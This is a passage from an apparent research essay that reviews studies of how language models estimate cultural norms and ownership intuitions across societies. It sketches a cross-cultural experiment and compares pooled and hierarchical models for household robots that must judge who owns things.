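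Today's models learn from far more text. Its origins are harder to trace, and nobody can yet count how much of it comes from Western societies. English dominates it, according to Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, but Indians and Nigerians write in English too. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to try to find the region of every document in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web pages for training language models. They could assign a region to only 26 percent of the 30.9 billion documents, since an address ending in .com could come from anywhere. Even their most confident labels matched the region declared on the page itself in only 41 percent of a sample.

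*Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large, free-to-use body of text that includes 199.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from American newspapers whose copyright has expired, but only 0.3 billion from Arabic books. Latin books supply 27.2 billion, about 90 times as much as Arabic ones. These figures partly reflect which libraries have scanned their books, and commercial models are trained on other mixtures of text.

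Premise 2 is therefore well supported for the early norm collections and for the language of training text, but it is a reasonable guess for the societies the text comes from. A model may still know about a society that makes up a small share of its training text, because one percent of the two FineWeb collections would be about 300 million documents. We can only find out what a model has learned about a society by testing the model.

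### Ninety societies and 150 scenarios

The largest such test so far is by Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used a 2023–2024 survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours with one of ten situations, such as kissing in a public park or bargaining in a restaurant. The ratings ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). They asked four language models to estimate the average rating in each society. They explored GPT-5's results first, then registered two predictions before testing the other three models.

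The models were good at judging what people generally accept. Within a society, their estimates had an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the survey ratings. They were much worse at judging how societies differ. Eriksson and colleagues measured this in two ways. For each scenario, they divided the spread of a model's estimates across societies by the spread that the survey found:

$$c=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the model's estimates}}{\text{standard deviation of the survey averages}}$$

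A ratio below 1 indicates *compression*, meaning the model underestimates the differences between societies. The other measure, the cross-cultural correlation *r*, shows whether the model gives higher ratings to societies that are more accepting.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose people in four societies rate how acceptable it is to take sugar from a neighbour's kitchen. The figures in this table are invented.

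| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Society D | *c* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | | |
| Model with the right order but half the spread | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Model with the right spread but the wrong order | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Model with both faults | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A developer could fix the model with the right order by doubling its estimates. Doubling wouldn't help the model with both faults, which would still advise people in society D against something they freely accept.

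All four real models had both faults.

| Model | Compression ratio *c* | Cross-cultural correlation *r* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Correcting for random noise in the survey and in the models' answers raises both measures only slightly, the ratios to between 0.47 and 0.54 and the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

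These two figures give a rough idea of how much a model's knowledge of particular societies is worth. Suppose somebody ignored the differences and gave every society the average rating of all 90. Leaving aside errors in the overall level, the model's squared error as a fraction of that person's is

$$1+c^2-2rc$$

This comes to about 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.98 for the two GPT models and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6. So tailoring estimates to each society reduced the models' error by between 0 and 9 percent. The true reduction is probably somewhat larger, because the formula uses averages and the correlations were higher for scenarios on which societies differ more.

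Compression is a smaller problem than the models' poor information about which behaviors each society accepts. In the same formula, the error is smallest when *c* equals *r*, so with correlations this weak, a model would have to estimate even smaller differences than these models do to minimize its error. If a developer stretched the estimates to their proper size (*c* = 1) and the correlation stayed at 0.25, the error would rise to 1.5.

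The survey's participants were not representative of their countries, and on average 70 percent of a society's participants were students. But their answers about belief in God and personal freedom varied between countries much as they do in nationally representative surveys. Asking GPT-5 specifically about university students hardly helped (0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general question). OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

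### Kissing, bargaining and other people's belongings

The models' accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for bargaining and 0.07 for talking. All four models were more accurate for behaviours that people tend to object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences of this kind, though they call the explanation provisional because it rests on only 15 behaviours.

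None of the 15 behaviours concerns other people's belongings. The list includes arguing, singing, crying, eating, using a phone and reading a newspaper, but not borrowing. Bargaining comes closest, but it concerns the price of an item whose owner is already clear.

If the suggested explanation is right, models should do best with property customs that outsiders have found striking enough to write about. Their training data may well include a good deal about kerekere in Fiji, but probably much less about whether a Korean student may drink her flatmate's milk, because hardly anyone thinks to write that down.

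Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether the models could estimate how norms had changed in 26 of the societies since a similar survey two decades earlier. Three of the four models got the direction of change right for 46 to 52 percent of scenarios. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right 56 percent of the time, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 65 percent. A model that cannot reliably tell how norms have changed would be a poor guide in a village like Tamboruna, where young families no longer accept their elders' rule about resting land.

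### Richer societies and local languages

The models' estimates were more accurate for societies that score higher on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The correlation between development and error ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. Eriksson and colleagues caution against taking this as plain evidence of bias against poorer countries. People in more developed societies had less unusual norms and distinguished more sharply between scenarios, and each of these was associated with smaller errors. After the researchers adjusted for both, most of the link with development disappeared, and in some models all of it did.

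One likely reason is that the models exaggerate the contrast between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour everywhere. Their ratings are spread 33 to 58 percent more widely than people's, so their estimates would fit best where people draw sharp contrasts. All four models also scored highest for Asian societies, ahead of Western ones, at recovering how societies differ from the world average. The models' closer estimates for Western countries may therefore not reflect much specific knowledge of those countries.

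Many people will speak to an assistant in their own language, so the researchers repeated part of the test in the survey languages of 16 societies. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the compression ratios rose from 0.41–0.47 to 0.58–0.82. Claude Opus 4.6's ratio doubled, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. By the formula above, that change would make its estimates of the differences worse. However, its overall error, which also reflects the general level of the ratings, fell slightly.

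Some of the extra variation may come from the language of the questions rather than from knowledge of the society. The researchers checked this by asking the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Using each country's own language brought the estimated differences closer to the surveyed ones in two of the four models.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner comparison, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The researchers scored how closely each model's estimated difference between the two countries matched the surveyed difference, where 1 would mean full agreement and 0 none. No model estimated this difference well, with scores ranging from −0.02 to 0.10 for English prompts and from −0.19 to 0.06 for Arabic ones.

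This is a concern for property norms because they often differ between people who share a language. The Achuar heard Espinoza's stories in Spanish, which is also the language of Ecuador's courts. An assistant that inferred property norms from the language alone would have no reason to treat a forest garden differently from a titled field.

### The models' own picture of America

*Western skew* is a model's tendency, when no society is named, to give judgments closer to those of Western people, especially Americans. To look for it, Eriksson and colleagues had each model rate the 150 scenarios with no country mentioned, then compared these default ratings with the ones the same model had given for each of the 90 societies. In three models, the default ratings were closest to those for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to those for Australia, with the United States second.

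The researchers then ranked the societies by how closely people's survey ratings matched each model's default answers. The United States ranked between fourth and 24th, depending on the model.

"Western skew" is therefore only partly accurate. A model given no location behaves much as it does when told it is in America, but it is also inaccurate about what Americans accept, so an assistant's default behavior could annoy a family in Ohio as well as one in Jordan.

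Other tests seem to disagree about the default because they compare different things. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate rules of thumb from 1 to 5, first with no country specified and then as someone from a particular country. The distance between the two sets of ratings, where 0 means identical, was 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China. Like the first comparison by Eriksson and colleagues, this one compared the model with its own portrayal of each country.

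In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) asked eight models 24 questions about work and life from a survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. They compared each model's scores with published scores for people in six countries. When the prompt named no country, five models came closest to the United States. GPT-4 came closest to Iran, followed by India, France and Japan.

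GPT-4 looks American in one study and rather Iranian in the other. The studies used different versions of the model and different questions, which may explain part of the discrepancy. But the results are also compatible, because a model can default to an inaccurate idea of Americans. Luther and Brown's distances also depend on constants that they added to centre the scores, so an exact ranking of countries is less reliable than it looks. Their most telling result may be that the two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were furthest from China, which suggests that a model's home country matters less than its training data.

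### Does naming the society help?

Naming a society does move a model's answers about manners away from American ones, but often too little or in the wrong direction. The wording of Premise 3, that a property model applies Western norms elsewhere "even when someone tells it where it is", is therefore not quite right for manners in general. If the four models had repeated American answers for every society, their ratings for the United States should have been typical of their ratings for all the named societies. But when Eriksson and colleagues ranked the 90 societies from most to least typical in each model, the United States came between 40th and 81st.

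Liu and colleagues found something similar using the plots of 80 films from China, India, Iran and the United States. They asked both GPT-4 and people from those countries to write rules of thumb that the plots brought to mind. Other people from the same countries judged GPT-4's rules to be more generic than the human ones but about as accurate, except for a small gap in accuracy on the Chinese films. Adding the country to the prompt made no significant difference. The plots already contained names and customs that revealed the setting, though, so naming the country may have added little information.

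Naming a country in the prompt can also lead a model to answer with a stereotype. Chinese raters moderately agreed that "It is bad to work all of the time", but GPT-4 most often disagreed when asked to answer as a Chinese person. When the prompt named no country, it agreed strongly, which was closer to the Chinese raters' view.

Luther and Brown are more optimistic. In seven of the eight models, naming the country reduced the overall distance between the model's answers and the six countries' scores, by 4 to 31 percent in the six models for which they give a percentage. But with Llama 3.1 the distance grew by 27 percent, and every model told to answer as a French person gave answers closer to the American scores than to the French ones.

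A developer can also state the norm itself instead of the place. In *NormAd*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to help write 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, then asked models whether a character's behavior was acceptable. Some prompts gave the exact rule, such as not eating with the left hand. Others gave only the country and a general value, such as hygiene in dining. With the exact rule, the best models of the time got just under 82 percent right, while people got over 95 percent. With the country and the value, the models stayed below 60 percent and people scored above 90, though the human figure comes from only 36 stories. Some of the models' errors therefore came from failing to apply a rule stated in the prompt.

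In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model write out the norms that apply to a situation and another use them in its answer. They tested this on 483 questions about culturally sensitive situations. When a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, answered directly, 52.4 percent of its answers mentioned at least one of the norms the question was meant to bring out. When a larger model trained for the task supplied the norms first, the figure was 76.8 percent.

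The special training may matter less than the extra step of writing out the norms. When a model of the same small size wrote them without that training, the figure was already 75.4 percent. This suggests that the small model had learned many of the norms but didn't use them when it answered directly. The result also bears on a question that Eriksson and colleagues leave open, whether their models lacked knowledge of particular societies or just didn't use it.

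Still, an answer counts as a success if it mentions a single matching norm, and a model that has just read a list of norms is likely to mention one. On another set of questions, the untrained small model's lists lowered the figure from 81.3 to 69.8 percent, partly because the researchers scored any failure to produce a list as zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot choose between conflicting norms, and that a norm may clash with what the user wants.

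The studies' results are fairly consistent once grouped by what the prompts supplied. A country's name alone gives modest and unreliable gains. A stated norm helps more, provided that it is correct and the model applies it. This favours giving a household robot a written rule, such as "ask before lending tools, except to Sara", over giving it only a country's name, such as "Namibia".

### Gifts, guests and a shared lunch

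Several of these tests cover gifts and hospitality, where things do change hands. *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?* (2024) describes EtiCor, a collection of about 36,000 norms on dining, visits, travel and business in five regions of the world. Latin America is one region, so the Achuar are in the same group as office workers in Buenos Aires. *Common to Whom?* (2026) looks at differences within India, which is a better scale for property norms. *CultureScope* (2025) divides etiquette into very narrow topics, such as the use of salt at the table.

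| Test | Topics closest to property |
|---|---|
| Eriksson and colleagues | Bargaining |
| NormAd | Gift-giving, visiting and eating |
| EtiCor | Dining and visits |
| *Common to Whom?* | Gift etiquette, ceremonial gifts and receiving visitors |
| *CultureScope* | Gifts for a host or for children, opening gifts and hospitality to guests |

These topics are about how to give and receive politely, not about borrowing, taking something without asking or turning down a request. In NormAd, models did worst on gift-giving, the topic nearest to property.

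NormAd's source helps explain the gap. Rao and colleagues took their norms from the Cultural Atlas, a website that Australian organisations set up to teach Australians about other cultures. Such guides are written for visitors, so they cover what to bring and when to take off your shoes, but there is little reason to include what a cousin may take from the kitchen.

One story from NormAd does involve sharing. Alex is having lunch at a friend's house when another friend arrives unexpectedly, and Alex immediately offers the newcomer some of the meal. The correct answer for Mexico is "neutral", because the accompanying rule is about complimenting the food, not sharing it. A model that said Alex had behaved well would be marked wrong. The story therefore tests whether a model notices that a rule is irrelevant, and a high score on it would reveal nothing about whether people in Mexico expect Alex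 to share. The story also doesn't say whether Alex could have refused to share, which the people of Fransfontein would want to know.

In NormAd, the models recognised acceptable behaviour more reliably than unacceptable behaviour, and Rao and colleagues suspect this is because the models tend to agree. An assistant with that tendency would be too quick to approve of a visitor taking a drill without permission.

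Tenzer and colleagues did include requests and refusals in their study, which had GPT-4.5 translate five workplace emails from English into Japanese. They give the example of a Japanese employee who, asked whether a report will be ready by five, replies "It is possible" to signal doubt. A literal translation would make his reply read as a promise. They found that tailoring the prompt to Japanese culture could improve how well the translations fitted. A model would need a similar grasp of indirect speech to recognise Sarah's "I have none" as a refusal, but the emails asked for favours such as a later deadline, not for goods such as sugar.

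## How language models' ownership judgments compare with people's

One study has asked language models directly who owns things. Xiao and colleagues, who work in Beijing, wrote the Competing Ownership Attribution Task, a set of 42 short disputes in which two to four parties have some claim to the same thing. In one dispute, a man borrows a music box, sells it to an unsuspecting buyer, and disappears. In another, a walnut falls from a branch that has grown over the neighbour's plot. In a third, a dragon-boat team splits in two and both halves want the flag.

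The researchers compared 108 adults, recruited online in China, with 24 configurations of language models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each respondent divided 100 points among the parties to a dispute, giving a party more points the more strongly the disputed thing seemed to belong to them. The researchers asked for intuitions, not legal opinions. Each configuration judged every dispute five times. Both people and models read the disputes in Chinese, and the prompts did not name a society.

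### Measuring the distance between two answers

To compare two answers, the researchers used the *total variation distance*, which is the share of the points that someone would have to move to turn one answer into the other. If the two answers give party *i* the fractions *p* and *q* of the points, the distance is

$$d=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

Suppose that a person gives the music box's original owner 80 points, the man who sold it 0 and the buyer 20, while a model gives them 50, 10 and 40. The distance is

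$$\tfrac12\big(|0.8-0.5|+|0-0.1|+|0.2-0.4|\big)=0.30$$

Similarity is one minus the distance, so it is 0.70 here. On average, two participants were about this similar (0.700), as were a participant and a model (0.698). Two models were much more similar to each other (0.829).

The match between the first two figures is less impressive than it looks, because a model can be as similar to people as they are to one another without giving an answer that any of them would give. Suppose that half of all people give everything to one party and the other half give everything to the other. Two people picked at random then have an average similarity of 0.5. A model that always answers 50–50 also has a similarity of 0.5 with each person. The participants also disagreed a great deal. For comparison, people who divided their points at random in a two-party dispute would have an average similarity of 0.67.

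On average, the models divided the points more evenly than people did. Xiao and colleagues measured evenness with normalised entropy, which is 0 when one party gets everything and 1 when all parties get the same. The average was 0.788 for the models and 0.506 for people. With two parties, these values correspond to splits of about 76–24 and 89–11.

The researchers also sorted the disputes by whether the answers clustered around one judgment, formed distinct groups or were simply scattered.

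| Pattern of answers | Disputes, people | Disputes, models |
|---|---|---|
| One shared judgment | 18 | 28 |
| Distinct groups | 14 | 5 |
| Scattered | 10 | 9 |

People split into groups over 14 of the disputes. In 11 of these, the models agreed on a single judgment, and in the other three their answers were scattered without forming groups.

### The sword, the tent and the amber

The table shows some of the disputes in which people or models clustered. Each figure is the most central answer in its cluster.

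| Dispute | Points for | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit woven from someone else's grass | The weaver | 90 | 80 |
| Sword forged from someone else's iron | The smith | Two groups: 14 and 70 | 70 |
| Tent that a couple shared | The partner who bought it | Two groups: 51 and 100 | 70 |
| Amber lost to a wave | The later finder | 100 | Two groups: 40 and 70 |
| Cottage that a stranger lived in for years | The absent heir | 89 | 45 |
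| Phone number reassigned by mistake | The first user | Three groups: 0, 50 and 100 | 25 |

In the sword case, the models' shared judgment matched that of the larger group of people, who favoured the smith. It did not reflect the view that the sword mostly belongs to whoever supplied the iron. In the tent case, people were divided between joint ownership and ownership by the buyer alone, and the models' shared figure matched neither group's answer.

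In the amber scenario, someone digs a piece of amber out of the sand on a public beach, but a wave carries it off before she can pick it up, and another person finds it nearby. The participants gave everything to the second person. This follows the strict rule of first possession, under which uncovering a thing does not count as taking hold of it. A New York court reached a similar verdict in 1805, when it held that chasing a fox did not make a hunter its owner. Both groups of models instead split the points, giving the first person at least 30, whereas a model that simply repeated the strict Western rule would have given her none.

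People gave the maker an average share 43 points lower for a necklace made of someone else's gold than for the grass rabbit, while the models' average was only 21 points lower. People apparently gave more weight than the models to the value of the material, but the disputes also differ in other ways, since weaving grass and making jewellery are different kinds of work.

The models gave a later holder 16 points more in disputes where others regard that holder as the owner than in related disputes without such recognition, while people gave the holder about 4 points less. Casiraghi, Faigenbaum and colleagues (2018) reported in *Social Validation Influences Individuals’ Judgments about Ownership* that other people's acknowledgement affects ownership judgments. The participants in China may therefore have been reacting to something else in these particular stories, such as the strength of the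 earlier owner's claim.

### Why an even split is not neutral

A number in the middle may not be a fair compromise between people who disagree. Suppose the couple with the tent has separated, and the man, who did not buy it, asks a household assistant to hand it over for the weekend. People who gave the buyer 100 points would say he needs her permission, while those who gave her 51 would say he has nearly as much right to the tent as she does.

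An assistant whose model gives her 70 points can't give him 30 percent of a tent, so its decision won't be a compromise even though the score looks like one. If it treats everyone with a substantial score as an owner, he gets the tent, and those who think it is hers alone are completely overruled. If it sides with whoever has the most points, he gets nothing, and the other group is overruled.

An exactly even split is also a problem because it is one of the views in dispute. In the phone number example, a 50–50 answer would match the middle group's view and contradict the other two groups' views.

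The average also hides how much people disagree, which is what the assistant most needs to know. An average of fifty points each might mean that nearly everyone thinks the couple owns the tent together, or that half of people think it is entirely hers and half think it is entirely his. The assistant can let either of them take the tent in the first case, but in the second it should expect a quarrel and ask both of them before doing anything.

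The models may contain more information about such disagreements than their answers show. Xiao and colleagues asked each model for a judgment, and they suggest also asking it to estimate how many people hold each view. They also point out that nobody has checked whether a model's points predict what it does when it controls a robot or an account.

### What this does to premise 3

Under premise 3, models apply Western norms even when someone names another society. If this bias were strong and affected every kind of dispute, the models' judgments should have differed from the Chinese participants' judgments much more than those participants differed from one another. On average, they did not. This is some evidence against that version of the premise, but not strong evidence, because answers in the middle score well on this average.

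A model's country of origin made little difference either. Xiao and colleagues also report energy distance, which compares the whole spread of a model's answers with that of people's answers, with 0 meaning that the two are identical. The 10 models from Chinese developers average 0.30 and the 14 from American developers average 0.36, or 0.33 without three small, older American models. The closest model to people was Qwen 3.8 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 0.187.

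The study had only Chinese participants, which is the main obstacle to a firmer conclusion. In one case, a stranger moves into a cottage he thinks is abandoned, repairs it and lives there for years, until the neighbours regard it as his. The participants still gave the heir 89 points, while the models slightly favoured the stranger. The models' tendency might reflect Western thinking, since Western law sometimes lets a long-term occupier become the owner, or it might equally be one that no society shares. If Americans had judged the same case and given the heir 45 points, the Western explanation would be much more likely, and if they had given him 89, it would be wrong.

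China may also be too easy a test. *Chinese preschoolers' ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2021) found that even young children in China used the first-possession rule when a story gave no other clue to ownership. People in cities who buy what they use and mostly own it individually may agree about many everyday objects, whether they live in Chengdu or Chicago. The disputes also concern who owns a thing, not whether the owner may refuse a request for it, so they don't test demand sharing, which is among the largest differences that anthropologists have described.

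The prompts named no society, but writing them in Chinese strongly hinted at one. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that GPT gives more weight to relationships and context when it answers in Chinese than when it answers in English. MIT Sloan reports the same shift for ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute how robust these tendencies are. If they are real, the Chinese prompts may have moved the models' judgments closer to the participants', or even made the models divide things more evenly. Repeating the same disputes in English would show whether this happened, and would take little effort.

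### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have presented the same ownership disputes to both language models and several human populations. The closest work is González Bonorino and colleagues' ChatGPT simulation of small-scale societies. In the ultimatum game, the simulated villagers rejected offers more often than real ones did. The researchers suggest a better check: simulate a population that nobody has tested, then run the experiment there.

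The missing experiment would start with the 42 disputes and add Espinoza's stories about the wounded animal and the house on the hill, in which the Achuar favoured the first possessor of the animal but not of the land. The land story would need one version in which the second man has built his house and another in which he has only sat down. Respondents should also be able to give points to the community or to nobody. In some new stories, a neighbour should ask for sugar or a motorbike, and respondents should say whether the owner may refuse. The events in *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases* would also be useful because they vary in a controlled way, unlike the grass and gold cases.

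The human samples should include Americans and Chinese, several Achuar villages instead of one, and a community such as Fransfontein, where it is hard to refuse requests to share. A sample from Quito would help distinguish Achuar judgments from those of other Ecuadorians who speak Spanish. Since many Achuar villagers don't read, they could answer by dividing ten pebbles among drawings of the claimants.

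The models would answer first with no society named, then with the society named, and then with both the society named and its local rule stated. Eriksson and colleagues used the first two conditions to study manners. Each condition should run in at least two languages to separate the effect of naming the society from the effect of the language.

The result to look for is whether a model that knows where it is still leans towards American answers. Let *M* be the average number of points that the model gives the first possessor, and let *H* be the average that people give. Then

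$$w=\frac{M-H_{\text{local}}}{H_{\text{US}}-H_{\text{local}}}$$

is 0 if the model matches the local people and 1 if it matches the Americans. It is useful only for disputes over which the two populations clearly differ. Suppose that the points came out like the percentages in Espinoza's study, so that the first possessor got 92 from Americans and 65 from the Achuar for game, and 81 and 38 for land. The model's answers in this table are invented.

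| Model's answer when told it is in an Achuar village | *w*, game | *w*, land | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 for game, 78 for land | 0.93 | 0.93 | American norms persist, which supports premise 3 |
| 67 for game, 42 for land | 0.07 | 0.09 | The model follows local norms, which counts against premise 3 |
| 38 for game, 38 for land | −1.00 | 0.00 | The model assumes that the Achuar care little about first possession |

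The model in the last row would not be applying Western norms, so premise 3 would be false of it, but it would still judge that the animal does not belong to the man most villagers consider its owner. Testing only the land case would miss this error, because the model is exactly right about the land. Naming a society changed the models' answers about manners without making them much more accurate. If the same is true of ownership, errors of this kind are quite likely.

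Results from one society could not settle whether premise 3 is true. Refuting it would require models to come close to local answers in most of the places where those answers differ from American ones. Supporting it would require *w* to stay well above 0 in many of those places even when the prompt names the society. If *w* then dropped when the prompt stated the local rule, the models could apply the rule but either had not known it or had not recalled it from the society's name alone.

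Researchers would have to compare the whole spread of answers, not just the averages, and ask the models how many villagers hold each view. A model could match the Achuar average for land by giving everyone 38 points, even though the villagers were split between 0 and 100. Researchers would also need new stories, because Espinoza's dissertation is online with its stories and results, and a model that gives the right answer about Kunampi and Nanki may only have been trained on it.

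## What one model does when societies disagree

Suppose a company had the results of such an experiment from every society where it sells household robots. Its engineers would still have to decide how much the answers from one society should affect the model's judgments in another. They could fit one model to everyone's answers, fit a separate model for each society, or choose something in between.

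### Pooled, conditioned and partially pooled models

All three kinds of model estimate the probability that a claimant *a* owns a thing, given the facts *x* of the case, such as who arrived first and who built a house. A *pooled model* is fitted to all societies' data together and uses only these facts:

$$P(a\text{ owns it}\mid x)$$

It therefore gives the same answer everywhere. A *conditioned model* also uses the society *s* whose norms apply:

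$$P(a\text{ owns it}\mid x,s)$$

Someone can tell the model which society this is, or the model can infer it from clues such as the local language. A prompt can name the society for a language model, but doing so improved results only modestly and unreliably in the tests on manners.

The third option is a *partially pooled* or *hierarchical* model. It lets each society give its own weights to the facts, but assumes that these weights scatter around a common average:

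$$\log\frac{P(a\text{ owns it}\mid x,s)}{1-P(a\text{ owns it}\mid x,s)}=\beta_s\cdot x,\qquad \beta_s\sim \text{Normal}(\mu,\Sigma)$$

Here β<sub>*s*</sub> is the list of weights for society *s*, μ is the average list, and Σ describes how much societies differ from it. *Bayesian hierarchical analysis of a multifaceted program against extreme poverty* (2021), which compares households in several countries, explains why such a compromise might be useful. Estimating each country separately assumes that results from one country provide no information about another, while pooling the countries assumes that the true effect is the same in every country. Neither assumption is very plausible for ownership.

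### The Achuar hill as a worked example

The Achuar and American judgments about the hill show how much the choice of model matters. The figures here are illustrative. Each American in Espinoza's study read stories from one of three sets, so about a third of the 1,935, or 645 people, would have judged the land. Suppose that each of them and each of the 35 Achuar gave one answer, and that 80 percent of the Americans and 38 percent of the Achuar named the first possessor. The pooled rate is

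$$\frac{645\times 0.80+35\times 0.38}{645+35}\approx 0.78$$

A pooled model that has to pick one man will therefore always pick the first possessor. A conditioned model will pick the first possessor when answering Americans, but when answering the Achuar it will pick the man who intends to build.

| Model | Agrees with Americans | Agrees with Achuar | Agrees overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 80% | 38% | 78% |
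| Conditioned | 80% | 62% | 79% |

The pooled model's answers contradict those of most villagers, but correcting this raises the overall score by only about one percentage point, or eight answers out of 680. An engineer who looked only at the overall score could easily decide that the conditioned model wasn't worth the trouble. She would notice the problem if she averaged the two societies' scores, giving each equal weight, because the pooled model would then get 59 percent and the conditioned model 71.

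Collecting equal numbers of answers from each society would not fix the pooled model. With 35 Americans and 35 Achuar, the pooled rate would be 0.59, so the model would still name the first possessor. It would switch only if the Achuar supplied more than 71 percent of the answers, and then its answer would match those of only 20 percent of the Americans. Premise 2 is that the training data come mostly from a few Western societies, but more varied data help only if the model can give different answers in different places.

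Even the model conditioned on society gets 38 percent of the Achuar answers wrong, because a person's society indicates what most villagers think but not whether that person agrees with them.

Predicting a villager's opinion is also not quite the same as finding out who owns the hill. A villager may think Kunampi deserves to own it but accept that the community has given it to Nanki. If the community has a recognised way of settling such disputes, a robot should look for the resulting decision instead of counting opinions. It may not find one in Tamboruna, where even the leaders avoid the question.

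### How much to borrow from other societies

A hierarchical model is most useful where the engineers have only a few answers. For a single rate, such as the share of people who name the first possessor, its estimate is approximately

$$\frac{n}{n+k}\times\text{local rate}+\frac{k}{n+k}\times\text{average rate elsewhere}$$

where *n* is the number of local answers and *k* is the variation among people within a society divided by the variation between societies. Suppose that the average elsewhere is 0.70 and *k* is 6. (Both figures are invented.) With 35 Achuar answers the estimate is 0.43, so the model correctly names the man who means to build. If two out of five people in another village named the first possessor, the estimate there would be 0.56, and the model would name the first possessor too. That is reasonable, since five answers could easily mislead it. At the Achuar rate of 0.38,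 the model would change its answer after a little more than ten people.

According to *A Bayesian Hierarchical Framework for Capturing Preference Heterogeneity in Migration Flows* (2024), the data determine how much pooling is appropriate. But this works only if the data cover a wide enough range of societies. If the engineers had studied mostly Western countries that barely differ from one another, *k* would have been much larger. With *k* at 96, the estimate for the Achuar would be 0.61 even with all 35 answers, and the model would need answers from more than 160 people, at the same rate, before it named the builder. A hierarchical model can therefore reproduce the Western bias of its data while appearing to allow for local differences.

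Some evidence suggests that partial pooling works for moral judgments. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) used answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In the paper's model, each person weighs features such as the pedestrians' ages, and these weights vary around a group norm. The model learned from eight of each person's answers and then predicted five more. It did better than models that gave everyone the same weights and one that learned about each person separately. But Kim and colleagues treated all the people in a test as one group, so the result supports pooling information across individuals more than across societies.

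Partial pooling can also carry what a model learns from one kind of dispute over to another. Suppose a model had the American answers about both game and land but only the Achuar answers about game. The Achuar log-odds of naming the first possessor of the animal were 1.82 lower than the American ones. If the model subtracted the same amount from the American log-odds for land, it would get 1.45 − 1.82 = −0.37, which is a probability of 0.41. Because that is below one half, the model would have named the builder without any Achuar judgments about land. The actual figure was about 0.38. A separate table of answers for each society and each kind of dispute couldn't have produced this prediction, though this is only one case and both Achuar figures come from the same 35 people.

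### Three kinds of failure

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, explain why a model does worse for one group than for another by dividing each group's error into three parts. *Variance* comes from having too few examples, *bias* comes from a model too rigid to fit the group, and *noise* is the disagreement that remains among cases with the same inputs. More examples reduce variance, but reducing bias takes a different model, and reducing noise takes new information about each case. When they predicted deaths among patients in intensive care, accuracy for cancer patients varied by as much as 20 percent between groups.

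In the worked example, the pooled model gets 62 percent of the Achuar answers wrong. The best possible model with the same facts and the name of the society would still get 38 percent wrong, so that part is noise. The other 24 points are bias, because the pooled model can't treat the Achuar differently. Chen and colleagues also prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can be equally accurate for both without more information or avoidable errors. Here the noise is 38 percent for the Achuar and 20 percent for the Americans. An engineer could equalize accuracy by making the robot less accurate for Americans, but this wouldn't help the Achuar.

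With property, it also matters what kind of mistake the model makes, because the remedies are different.

| Failure | Example | Remedy | Can more data mend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights on shared cues | The model takes the house into account but gives too much weight to arriving first | Learn that society's weights | Yes, if the data come from there and the model can use the society |
| Missing category | The hill belongs to the community, but the model can only name a man | Add the category, then collect new answers | Not in the old format |
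| Wrong guess about the society | The robot takes an Achuar garden for a titled field | Find out whose norms apply there | Seldom |

**Wrong weights** are the easiest failure to fix. A model that already represents who came first and who will use the land only has to learn how much each fact counts. A few dozen answers may be enough for a rough estimate, but more answers won't remove the noise. There may be a lot of noise, since the Chinese participants in Xiao and colleagues' study shared a single judgment on fewer than half of the disputes. The engineers could reduce it by recording more about the people who answer. In Tamboruna, for example, knowing whether someone is an elder or a young parent would probably help predict what they think of a resting plot.

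**A missing category** is harder to detect because the data look complete. The question about the hill offers only Kunampi and Nanki as possible owners, so a thousand more Achuar could answer it without revealing that the community might own the hill. A model may also have no way to represent a claim that has lapsed or a duty to give. Tan and colleagues' robot, for example, cannot learn a rule that requires an owner to hand over sugar when a neighbour's child asks.

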